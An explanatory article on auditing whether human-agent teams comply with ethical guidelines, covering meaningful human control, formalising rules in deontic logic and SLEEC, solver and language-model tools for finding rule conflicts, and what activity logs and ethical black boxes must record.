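# Checking whether human-agent teams comply with ethical guidelines and codes of conduct

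## What a compliance check on a human-agent team compares

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents (software or robots) working on a shared task, such as a nurse and a triage program sorting emergency patients, or a soldier and a robot searching a building. Many of these teams work in fields that have written rules of conduct, including professional codes, laws, clinical guidelines and military orders on when force may be used. Here, "ethical guidelines" refers to all of these rules, even laws, which the term does not ordinarily cover. Behavioural compliance is the degree to which the whole team's behaviour matches the ethical guidelines that an authority has issued for its task. A compliance check is a procedure for finding out how closely they match.

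A compliance check compares what a human-agent team did with what the rules allow. At a bank's customer desk, for example, a software agent reads incoming messages and drafts replies, and an employee reads each draft and sends it. The bank's code of conduct prohibits staff from discussing an account with anyone except its holder. A man writes to ask whether his wife's salary has arrived. The agent drafts a reply with the date and the amount, and the employee, who has forty messages waiting, sends it. The team has broken the code, even though the figures were right, the man meant no harm, and his wife would not have minded.

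### Where the measure comes from

Scoring a team in this way grew out of the principle of meaningful human control, which requires that people can steer an AI system by their moral reasons and answer for what it does. The campaign group Article 36 put the principle forward in the dispute over autonomous weapons, arguing that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. The fear was of a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the principle its best-known philosophical form, with two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and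 deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Having a human present is not enough on this account, because a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has neither the information nor the options that control requires. The term has since spread to automated driving and healthcare, but *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds that its users have diverged in how they apply it.

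Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) found very few concrete methods for measuring meaningful human control, which makes a requirement for it hard to enforce. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, they proposed three measures as a start. The first is experienced control, the sense of control that the people in the team report in questionnaires and interviews. The second is behavioural compliance with ethical guidelines. The third is compliance with moral values, which they added because people can be disrespectful, dishonest or disloyal and still stay within the law. They suggested measuring it by asking people whether they found their team's behaviour ethically appropriate. Only the guideline measure has a standard that an outsider can read before the team starts work, while the other two depend on what the team's members say about themselves. In 2021 the guideline measure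 was still only a proposal, since the experiment in the same paper explored experienced control.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, a 2023 chapter on defence by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, again lists three measures but replaces guideline compliance with "moral ability" (whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation). The other two are experienced control and "values evaluation". The entry on values still contrasts them with "documented ethical guidelines", a phrase left over from the 2021 list, where it referred to the preceding measure. A compliance score may not have seemed worth collecting because written rules can be of little help in battle. In the chapter's example, fighters are shooting from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside, and the soldiers below can destroy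 it, enter it or withdraw. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that the principles of distinction (between combatants and non-combatants) and proportionality offer little guidance there.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) use the measure again under another name. They divide meaningful human control into subjective, normative and moral control, and define normative control as the control a person needs to make the team comply with norms that an external authority has issued. Although the paper was published in 2025, they ran its experiment in February 2021, before either of the earlier texts appeared. The role of compliance also changed, from being a component of meaningful human control in 2021 to being evidence for a component in 2025. That component is now a capacity of the person who leads the team, and Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance "weak" evidence for it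 because a team can keep the rules by coincidence.

### Four kinds of document

Van der Waa and colleagues name codes of conduct, laws and military rules of engagement as examples of ethical guidelines, and the 2025 experiment added a clinical guideline. These documents differ in ways that affect how useful a compliance verdict is.

| Document | Who issues it | How binding it is | How precise it is |
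|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | A professional body, or an employer for its own staff | Binds members or employees; breaches can lead to discipline, expulsion or dismissal | Mostly broad duties such as honesty, with some sharp prohibitions |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone it applies to; courts and regulators enforce it | Anything from an exact figure to "reasonable care" |
| Clinical guideline | A medical society or health authority | Usually advisory; a clinician may depart from it for good reason | Close on conditions and treatments, open on how to weigh one patient's case |
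| Rules of engagement | A military authority | Binding as orders; breaches can lead to military discipline | Often exact on places, targets and weapons, open on terms such as "hostile" |

The consequences of non-compliance depend on how binding the document is. Someone may have committed an offence if a team breaks a statute, but if the team departs from a clinical guideline, the clinician may have had an excellent reason, and the next step is to ask for it. A compliance rate of 90 per cent could therefore be respectable for a guideline but alarming for a criminal law.

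Precision is hard to judge because a document can be exact in each clause and still leave cases open. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of triage rules under which younger patients come before older ones, and fitter patients before unfit ones. Each rule is easy to apply alone, but together they do not settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. The official Dutch guidelines for crisis triage, which the researchers simplified for their experiment, go into some detail. For example, they give a healthcare worker who caught the virus on duty a stronger claim to care than a similar patient who did not. Even so, the researchers needed a medical expert to say which decisions complied.

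Most teams also work under several documents. A hospital team must follow privacy law, a professional code and a clinical guideline, and soldiers who follow their rules of engagement are still subject to the law of war. An action can comply with one document and breach another, so a finding that a team complied is incomplete unless it names the document.

### Why the team is the unit

Van der Waa and colleagues specify the behavior "produced by the entire" team, although it would be simpler to test the agent alone and leave the people to their supervisors. A case in which an agent advises and a person accepts shows why. In the 2023 chapter, Van Diggelen and colleagues mention an AI system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile. People further down the chain may rely on its labels when they use force. Suppose the rules of engagement permit fire only on hostile contacts, the agent labels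 a fishing boat hostile, and an officer accepts the label and fires. Checking only the agent would reveal a wrong label but no use of force, and checking only the officer would reveal that the officer fired on a contact reported as hostile, as the procedure allows. The breach, force against a boat that was not hostile, appears only when the two are examined together.

Conversely, a team can comply even when its agent errs. This would have happened if the bank employee had noticed the wife's salary in the draft and deleted it. A good score for the team therefore doesn't show that the agent is reliable, and the same agent may do much worse with a more hurried colleague.

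Evaluators also cannot treat the person's acceptance of the agent's advice as an independent second opinion. Van der Waa and colleagues list among the disadvantages of the advice design that people are "unknowingly biased" by the agent's decisions and can ignore its explanations under time pressure. Because the quality of the person's judgement depends partly on the advice, testing the person and the agent separately is not enough to test the pair.

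The whole team produces the behaviour that a compliance check scores, but organisations make the human members responsible for keeping to the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, guidelines use imprecise terms, such as a "hostile" act by an opponent or a treatment "proportional" to its risks, and people are believed to be better than machines at judging these terms in context. Second, people have legal personhood, which robots lack, so they can be held to account. Because only the humans answer for what the team does together, the check is fair only if the record also shows who contributed what.

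Deciding who belongs to the team is harder. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe a person at a base who instructs a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. The drone then flies by itself. If it meets a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions, they would say that the person failed to foresee this and could therefore lose meaningful control. An assessor who looked only at the flight would find no human in the team. Van der Waa and colleagues count the person who configures a system before the operation as a possible member, and Calvert criticises one framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is its only human agent. But the chain of earlier decisions has no natural end. The 2023 military chapter cites an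 analysis with 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. Whoever runs a check has to cut the chain somewhere and should state where, because the team may or may not include a human who can answer for the result, depending on the cut.

### The four steps, and what they are for

A check has four steps: rule, record, comparison and verdict.

At the bank, the assessor starts with the rule, which prohibits giving account information to anyone but the holder. The assessor then reads the record, or trace, which lists in chronological order the man's message, the agent's draft, any changes the employee made, and the reply that was sent. The record must also include facts about the world, such as who holds the account. If the husband and wife hold it jointly, the same reply complies, but the assessor can't learn that from any amount of detail about the agent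 and the employee. The assessor checks whether the reply contained account information and whether its recipient was a holder, then decides whether the reply complied. Verdicts on a month of replies give a compliance rate, which is the share of assessed decisions that complied.

Van den Bosch and colleagues followed the same steps in their pandemic triage experiment. They wrote simplified guidelines, recorded where the team sent each fictitious patient, compared that with a medical expert's ruling on which placements complied for that patient, and calculated the proportion of compliant decisions. They needed the expert because, as they note, guidelines seldom allow a fully automatic assessment in tasks of this kind. An error in one step can affect later ones. If a rule is vague, the expert has to guess which placements comply, and if the record is incomplete, a breach can be counted as compliant.

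Compliance checks have three main uses, each requiring different evidence. The first is to compare team designs, which set out who advises, who decides and who supervises. The triage experiment compared people working alone with three forms of collaboration with an agent. The compliance rate was 54 per cent overall and differed between these arrangements. A designer can learn from such differences even when every rate is low, provided that the teams faced similar cases and were held to the same standard.

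Establishing accountability after an event means finding out who did what and with what knowledge, and there may be only one case and no comparison group. British defence policy, which van Diggelen and colleagues quote in their 2025 paper, requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems so that someone is accountable for their outcomes. Finding that the team broke a rule doesn't settle who that is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so an officer with two seconds to accept or reject a label may have taken part in a breach and still not be the right person to blame. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues warn of a similar problem when an automated car suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who becomes the scapegoat for a design fault.

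The remaining use of the measure, and the one the TNO researchers devised it for, is to give evidence that people control the system. The United States Department of Defense, for example, requires that autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and developers need evidence that their systems meet this requirement. A single compliant decision is poor evidence because it could be due to luck. Van den Bosch and colleagues put more weight on systematic and sustained alignment with the guidelines, especially when other evidence supports it, such as the person's own explanation of the decisions.

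## Turning a written rule into one that can be checked

Most rules of conduct are written for people, who supply whatever the text leaves out. A care home may tell its staff to treat residents in a way that ensures their privacy and autonomy. A nurse can apply that rule when a half-dressed resident asks her to open the curtains, but an assessor cannot check a log of a robot's actions against it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) pairs this rule with a narrower one: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them unless the user is undressed. An assessor can check the narrower rule because a log can show the event, the act and the exception. However, it covers only curtains, and somebody had to decide that privacy outweighs the resident's own request.

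### The parts of a rule

A rule is ready for checking when a reader can point to its actor, its trigger, the act it requires or forbids, its deadline, its exceptions, and the duty that follows a breach. Take three invented rules for a team that consists of a drone, a ground robot, some soldiers and their leader:

- R1: The drone must not fly below 50 m over civilians unless the team leader has authorised it for that place.
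- R2: An agent that detects a possible hostile must tell the leader within 10 seconds.
- R3: If the drone breaks R1, it must climb above 50 m within 5 seconds.

| Part | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The drone | Any agent in the team | The drone |
| Trigger | Civilians are below | The agent detects a possible hostile | A breach of R1 |
| Act | Forbidden: flying below 50 m | Required: telling the leader | Required: climbing above 50 m |
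| Deadline | None, the ban is continuous | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Exception | The leader has authorised it for that place | None | None |
| Duty after a breach | R3 | None | None |

Each entry then needs to be defined in terms of things the record can contain. Fifty metres could mean height above the ground or above the take-off point, which are very different on a hillside. "For that place" could mean a street or a whole village, and it is unclear from R1 whether the authorisation lapses. The time limit in R2 could start when the camera captures the image or when the software classifies it. If classification takes 8 seconds and the message another 4, the team has broken R2 on the first reading but met it with 6 seconds to spare on the second.

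The empty cells can matter too. The rules set no further duty after a breach of R2, so once an agent has missed the deadline, it no longer has to tell the leader, even late. R2 also applies only when the agent detects something, so an agent that detects nothing because its lens is muddy doesn't break the rule.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, writes O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". With ¬ for "not", obligation is enough to define the other two:

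- F(p) = O(¬p): to forbid something is to require its absence.
- P(p) = ¬O(¬p): something is permitted if no duty rules it out.

A vertical bar introduces a condition, so O(p | c) means that p is obligatory when c holds. The three rules become:

- R1: F(low flight | civilians below and no authorisation)
- R2: O(tell the leader within 10 s | possible hostile detected)
- R3: O(climb above 50 m within 5 s | low flight, civilians below and no authorisation)

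Under this definition, the drone has the same kind of permission to fly at 20 m over an empty field, where no rule applies, as over a market where the leader has authorised it. The two cases differ if headquarters then bans all flight below 30 m. The permission over the field disappears, but the leader may well think the authorisation for the market still stands, so the rule-writer has to say whether the ban or the authorisation prevails.

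Logicians call a rule like R3 a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has already failed in another duty. Such rules are a problem for the usual reading of O(p), on which p holds in every ideal world, where all parties do as they should. In those worlds the drone never flies low without authorisation, so R3 never applies. A checker therefore has to find the moment of the actual breach in the record and start R3's five seconds there. It should also judge R1 and R3 separately. A drone that dips to 40 m and is back at 60 m four seconds later has broken R1 but complied with R3. Merging the rules into "stay above 50 m or else climb back within 5 seconds" would make the same flight count as fully compliant.

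### Agreements between people and agents

The notation leaves out who owes the duty to whom, which matters in a team. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) specify this in work agreements, which are explicit agreements between two members of a human-agent team. Each has a debtor (who owes the duty), a creditor (to whom it is owed), an antecedent (the condition) and a consequent (what is due). For R2, the debtor is the drone, the creditor is the leader, the antecedent is the detection of a possible hostile, and the consequent is O(tell the leader within 10 s). The paper has similar examples, including a ground robot obliged to notify a human about potentially hostile targets and a drone prohibited from flying above a village.

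An agreement begins as a proposal, which the other party accepts or rejects. Once accepted, it requires no action until the antecedent becomes true. The debtor then either satisfies it or violates it by missing the deadline. The parties can usually cancel it. Because they propose, accept, reject and cancel agreements by sending messages, a checker can use the message record to determine whether an agreement was in force at a given moment. For example, if the leader cancelled the reporting agreement at 14:02, the drone did not breach it by failing to report at 14:05.

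Agents can decline a work agreement, and there are good reasons to let them, for instance when an agent's battery won't last. But van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest using work agreements for rules of engagement, which no agent should be free to decline. The "policies" they describe alongside work agreements fit such rules better. A policy applies to a whole set of actors, as a law does, while a work agreement resembles a contract. R1 to R3 would all be policies, and work agreements would cover what the team settles for itself, such as which of two drones reports a man they have both seen.

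An agreement in human terms must also connect to something inside the machine. The paper calls this link a semantic anchor and gives the example of a robot whose human teammate wants to prohibit left turns. In one version, the developer adds a variable to the robot's program, and the prohibition sets it to false. In another, the robot steers by a map of how desirable each position is, and the prohibition lowers the values of positions to its left. The first version rules out left turns, but the second only discourages them, so the robot may still turn left if every other option has a lower value. In 2019 the researchers left open how to anchor an agreement in a neural network, where no single element corresponds to "left turn".

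### SLEEC rules

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and it is also the name of a small formal language for rules of these kinds. It stays close to English so that lawyers, ethicists and doctors can write in it. The basic form is "when trigger then response". Triggers and responses are events, which happen at an instant and start with a capital letter. Conditions refer to measures, which are values that the system can read at any time and which start with a small letter. "Within" sets a deadline, and "unless" introduces a defeater, a circumstance that cancels the response or replaces it with another. The drone rules could look like this:

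- R1: when PositionReport and civiliansBelow then not LowFlight unless authorisedHere
- R2: when PossibleHostileDetected then TellLeader within 10 seconds
- R3: when LowFlight and civiliansBelow and not authorisedHere then ClimbAbove50 within 5 seconds

An event has to trigger each rule, so the continuous ban in R1 becomes a test at every position report. The drone logs the event LowFlight whenever a report gives a height below 50 m. If it reports once a second, the check can miss a dip that lasts half a second. The language also has no way to specify who performs an action, because it was designed for a single agent. A team with two drones would need separate events such as Drone1TellsLeader and Drone2TellsLeader.

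SLEEC has a construct, "otherwise", for what to do when a response fails. For example, a rule can say that a robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visit the patient within the next 5. This construct is unsuitable for R3 because the standardised grammar in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) allows "otherwise" only after an act that the rule requires, and R1 forbids an act. An agent that carries out the fallback also counts as having fulfilled the whole rule. That is reasonable for a late examination, but it would mean that a drone that flew low counted as compliant once it carried out the fallback.

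*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of stakeholders can write such rules. Engineers first list what the agent can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then choose the principles that apply and look for a proxy for each one, meaning something concrete that can stand in for it. For example, assent can stand in for autonomy, and a robot with speech recognition can register assent. The group writes the rule from the proxy and the capability. If a rule needs a capability that the agent lacks, they go back to the list of capabilities. If they can't find a coherent combination of rules and capabilities, they stop the project, which the paper treats as a valid outcome. Engineers can use the finished rules as guardrails on the running robot.

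The paper's example is ALMI, a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and that calls for help in an emergency. One rule makes the robot call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another makes it call within 4 minutes if the user is lying on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes. Both look sensible, but suppose that the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must now call within 2 minutes and must not call for another 3. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to 1 minute. (Their table of rules gives the original ban as 4 minutes and their discussion as 3, which is a fair illustration of how easily prose and formal rule drift apart.)

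The repair has a moral drawback that the logic does not capture. A user who clearly refuses help is now guaranteed only one minute instead of four, even when there is no smoke. Adding an exception for smoke would not fix this, because SLEEC evaluates a defeater when the trigger occurs, here the fall, and the alarm comes later.

The fall rule would also prevent the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious and needs it most, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

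### Finding conflicts, redundancies and missing rules

A careful reader can find such faults by hand in two rules, but this is much harder with thirty, so Feng and colleagues built a tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, to find them. It treats a trace as a sequence of moments, each with a time, the events that happen and the value of every measure. L(Rules) is the set of all possible traces that keep every rule. Most faults can then be checked by testing whether a particular set of traces is empty. The tool translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to a solver, which either produces a trace in that set or proves that the set is empty.

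| Fault | Definition | Example with the drone rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(Rules) ever triggers the rule | A new rule forbids telling the leader for a minute after any detection, so every detection leads to a breach of it or of R2 |
| Situational conflict | After a certain history, no continuation keeps all the rules | A new rule forbids telling the leader for 60 seconds after a jamming alert, and the drone detects a possible hostile 5 seconds after one |
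| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves L(Rules) unchanged | A new rule gives agents 30 seconds to tell the leader about a possible hostile, which R2 already ensures |
| Over-restriction | L(Rules) contains no trace that achieves a stated purpose | The drone should be able to drop medicine into a crowded square from 20 m without authorisation |
| Insufficiency | L(Rules) contains a trace with a stated undesirable behaviour | The drone flies low over a crowd on an authorisation from last week |

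R3 shows a limit of the definitions in the table. Once the tool is given the fact that every LowFlight comes with a PositionReport, no trace in L(Rules) can trigger R3, because triggering it requires a breach of R1. R3 then counts as both vacuously conflicting and redundant, although it is a good rule. The puzzle about ideal worlds arises again here because L(Rules) contains only traces in which everyone complies. The practical answer is to analyse R3 without R1.

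Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a drone that detects tree diseases, a robot that helps people dress, a system that directs patients through emergency triage, and ALMI. Eight stakeholders (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system, and reviewed them by hand before the analysis. The tool took less than a minute per system and still found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 over-restrictions and 38 insufficiencies that the stakeholders accepted as real. These counts add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appears to be the same 233 rules.

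The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had removed them. It did find 20 situational conflicts, which such a review easily misses. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values. The tool's method also misses situational conflicts in which no response is blocked at the moment of the trigger.

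More than half of the faults were gaps, and all nine systems had them. Of the stakeholders' repairs, 60 per cent added a rule and 10 per cent removed one. The solver can only look for undesirable behaviour that somebody has described. The 38 gaps are therefore concerns that the stakeholders thought of but had not covered, and the method does not estimate how many concerns nobody thought of. Six further concerns were spurious because the stakeholders had described them too broadly. The stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although the team kept them apart from the people who developed the method.

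Such a tool is more necessary when rules are written thoroughly. In the other 2024 study, Feng and colleagues had one pair of experts write rules for a health app without guidance. Their rules had no conflicts or redundancies, largely because they covered few of the app's capabilities. Another pair worked systematically through every capability of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules, too many to validate by hand, with 34 faults by the paper's count. The pairs then swapped systems and repeated the exercise with automated checks. They removed every fault within about three rounds, but spent at least twice as long.

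Non-specialists also struggled with the first version of the tool. According to Kolyakov and colleagues, it did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so stakeholders had to guess why their rules failed. Its reports also listed the value of every measure at every moment. A new version fixes both problems. Four practitioners all worked faster with it than with the old one, but each used the two versions on different systems, and some of the gain came from auto-completion.

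### What language models add, and how often they err

A solver does not interpret the meaning of names. If the radio-silence rule said "not Transmit" instead of "not TellLeader", LEGOS-SLEEC would find no conflict with R2 until somebody stated that telling the leader is a form of transmission. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest such relations for the nine systems. It suggested 103, of which a majority of the stakeholders accepted 53 and rejected 50, an error rate of 49 per cent. The rate ranged from 5 wrong out of 20 for the triage system to 8 out of 9 for a system that manages drivers' attentiveness in partly automated cars. The accepted relations exposed 13 further faults, including six vacuous conflicts that the earlier analysis had missed. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. Having a model suggest relations for people to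 review may still make sense. The review took the stakeholders between 4 and 30 minutes per system, which the researchers consider faster than finding the relations by hand, although they did not time that alternative.

Language models can also explain a conflict once a solver has found it. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that gives a model the rules, the solver's output and a description of the system, and asks it to explain the conflict in plain language and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. With the model, both groups repaired all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, each had repaired two when time ran out. Both groups worked with the model first and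 then without it on a different system, so practice should have helped the unassisted round and tiredness should have hurt it. Participants also complained that some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors. Syntax errors are easy to notice, but a repair that compiles could weaken a user's right to refuse help without anyone noticing, so someone with authority over the rules has to approve each repair.

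Translating the law itself is a harder task. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tests several ways of prompting models to turn passages of law into defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. One variant splits the work, with one model extracting the basic terms and another writing the rules. The study judges the output by six questions, and R1 shows what each would catch:

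- **Completeness:** do the rules cover the whole passage, including the leader's power to authorise?
- **Syntax:** is each rule well formed?
- **Meaning:** does it express what the passage says?
- **Modality:** is the ban still a ban, and has the exception stayed an exception, or has it become a duty to fly low wherever the leader allows it?
- **Preconditions:** has "for that place" survived?
- **Names:** do R1 and R3 use the same term for civilians? If they don't, a breach of R1 will never trigger R3.

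A rule that fails one of the last five questions automatically fails all the later ones. The score for names, the last question, is therefore the share of rules with no fault on any of the five, and a low score could come entirely from bad syntax. This makes an error rate from such a study hard to interpret without the scores for the earlier questions. The researchers also found that the output varied between runs even when they fixed the settings that should make it repeatable. Somebody must therefore approve one translation for a compliance check and keep it unchanged, since otherwise two assessors could score the same team against different rules. Calinescu and colleagues proposed a cautious process in 2026, in which people write the rules and a language model helps repair conflicts.

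### Terms that need judgement

No translation, human or automatic, removes the difficulty of deciding what a word like "civilian" or "hostile" covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park clearly applies to a car, but it is debatable whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called the feature of language behind this "open texture". Lon Fuller, who disagreed with Hart about how judges should decide such cases, asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to place in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

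"Possible hostile" in R2 works the same way. A man aiming a rifle at the team is in the core, and a farmer carrying a shotgun home at dusk is in the penumbra. The rule-writer could replace the term with something a machine can recognise, such as "a person holding a long-barrelled object". The rule would be easy to check, but it would cover the farmer and miss a man with a pistol. Hart thought that legislators cannot avoid this problem by drafting more carefully, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Calinescu and colleagues quote a similar remark by Alan Turing about rules of conduct, and they say that criteria for when a set of rules is sufficient still need work.

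Rules fall into three groups according to how an assessor can deal with them:

| Group | Example | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can check it | The robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm | Runs the rule against the log |
| It needs judgement | The drone does not fly below 50 m over civilians without authorisation | Takes heights and times from the log and asks an expert who counts as a civilian |
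| It is too vague for either | The team shows respect for the local community | Returns it to the rule-writer |

Which group a rule belongs to depends on how its terms are defined. If "detects a possible hostile" means that the agent's software has logged that label, a machine can check all of R2, but the agent with the muddy lens will pass. If it means that the agent had a possible hostile in view, an expert has to look at the images. A machine can check the height and the number of seconds in R3, but a breach of R1 triggers the rule, so R3 also depends on what "civilians" means. It is therefore better to sort clauses than whole rules, so that experts check only the clauses that need them.

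A rule that requires judgement is easy to confuse with a vague one, because experts may disagree about both. To tell them apart, the assessor can ask the experts to describe an act that would clearly break the rule. Anyone can do this for R1, and experts disagree only about borderline cases. For "respect for the local community", one expert may think of noise at night and another of filming women in their courtyards, and neither can derive the answer from the text. The rule-writer can turn each of these into a separate rule, as happened when the care home's sentence about privacy became a rule about curtains. Until then, the assessor should list the rule as unassessed and leave it out of the compliance rate, since counting it as kept would raise the team's score without any evidence.

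## Recording what the team did and matching it to the rules

An assessor can apply a checkable rule only to what somebody has recorded. Suppose the team with the drone, the ground robot and the soldiers leaves this trace of one minute's work. At 14 seconds the leader orders, "search this street closely". At 20 seconds the drone drops to 40 m over civilians, and at 27 seconds it climbs back above 50 m. At 40 seconds its software detects a possible hostile, and at 48 seconds it reports him to the leader.

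The team works under the same three rules. R1 bans flight below 50 m over civilians unless the leader has authorised it for that place. R2 requires an agent to report a possible hostile within 10 seconds, and R3 requires the drone to climb above 50 m within 5 seconds of breaching R1. The verdict depends on whether the leader's order counts as authorisation. The leader named a place, as R1 requires, but didn't mention height, and the drone could have searched the street closely from 60 m with a zoom lens.

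| Rule | If the order counts as authorisation | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Kept | Broken from 20 s to 27 s |
| R2 | Kept, with 2 s to spare | Kept, with 2 s to spare |
| R3 | Does not apply | Broken, because the drone had to be above 50 m by 25 s |

An assessor can run the check on both readings of the order and then ask an expert only what the order meant.

### What a trace must hold

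Five entries are enough to fill in that table only because they contain the right details. If the log had read "leader orders search", nobody could have judged whether the order authorised a low flight. The trace should therefore record each message word for word, with its sender, recipient and time, and name the member who performed each action.

The times have to come from clocks that agree. The drone's clock supplies the time of the detection, but the time of the report may come from the leader's tablet. If the tablet is 3 seconds behind the drone's clock, the report that seems to have taken 8 seconds actually took 11, and the team broke R2. This is less of a risk for R3 because the drone logs both the descent and the climb.

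When an agent advises a person, the trace needs to include the advice as the person saw it, the person's response, and what the team then did. If the bank logged only its outgoing replies, the log would not show whether the employee had rewritten the agent's draft or sent it unchanged.

The trace also has to show what each member knew at the time, which may differ from the facts. The drone's software may have classified the civilians in the street as parked motorcycles, and the leader's screen may have shown only a map. Calinescu and colleagues use a format that covers the agent's knowledge by recording the values a robot reads next to the events. In their example, the home robot ALMI reads at mealtime that the user is not busy, tells him about the meal and goes to fetch ingredients. The user then falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to read that he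 agrees to a call and contact emergency support, which exceeds the rule's four-minute limit. An engineer can see from this trace when the delays occurred, and that the robot had the user's agreement when it called. The trace came from a tool that searched a model of the design for breaches before anyone built the robot, but a working robot could keep its log in the same format.

Failures to act are hard to establish because they leave no entry in the log. If the drone had never reported the man, the log would have gone from the detection to the next event. To establish an omission, the assessor needs the event that created the duty, the deadline, and some assurance that the recorder was working in between. Engineers can provide that assurance with a "heartbeat", an entry that the recorder writes every second even when nothing happens. The trace should also include the raw images, because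 a heartbeat doesn't show what the agent missed due to a muddy lens.

### Why people are harder to record than agents

An engineer can record everything that a piece of software receives. A recorder can store the image that the drone's classifier received and the label it returned, and an investigator can later run the same classifier on the same image. What the leader knew can't be recorded this way. A screen recording shows what was displayed but not whether the leader looked at it, and an eye tracker shows where the leader looked but not what the leader understood. Much of what the leader knew may also have come from sources that neither one captures, such as a shout across the street or a briefing the day before.

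It is especially hard to interpret a person's decision to accept advice. The bank's log shows that the employee pressed "send" on an unchanged draft. She may have checked who held the account and agreed with the agent, or she may have trusted it without checking. Two seconds is too short to read the draft and look up the account, but twenty seconds is weak evidence that she did, because she may have spent them on the phone. A better method is to ask the person for a decision before the advice appears and to log both. However, this takes time and changes how the team works, so the results may not apply to colleagues who see the draft first.

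Interviews fill some of the gaps. An employee who has heard about the complaint may sincerely remember doubts she never had, so it's better to interview her before she knows how the case turned out. Asking her during the task interrupts it and draws her attention to the issue, so the assessor can't tell whether she would have noticed it on her own.

An organisation should also limit what it records. Microphones throughout a hospital ward would pick up patients and their visitors, and staff who know they are being recorded may have difficult conversations elsewhere. The resulting trace may hold a thousand entries a minute for the agent and two or three for the person, so an investigator will find the agent's mistakes more easily, even if the person made more.

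### Black boxes and legal duties to log

Aviation has recorded its human-machine teams for decades. From early on, flight recorders captured how pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, and a separate recorder captures voices in the cockpit. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots need an equivalent that continuously records sensor data and the robot's internal state. Without one, they thought, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one, not because it evaluates anyone's ethics.

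*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder stores what the robot sensed, what it told its motors to do, where they actually moved, and what it decided, with dates and times. It has separate fields for its own clock and the robot's in case they disagree. Dates need care, as the draft's sample record shows, because it is dated 20 April 2022 but lists a latest entry from 1 May. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like a robot to use the record to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they concede that this would break the one-way rule.

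The draft standard has three weaknesses as a source of evidence for checking a team's compliance. Its table of operational data lists 18 fields but requires only two, the robot's clock time and a checksum that reveals damaged records. Making the sensor fields optional is understandable, because sensors vary from robot to robot, but the robot's decision and the reason for it are optional too. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard without recording why the drone went down to 40 m.

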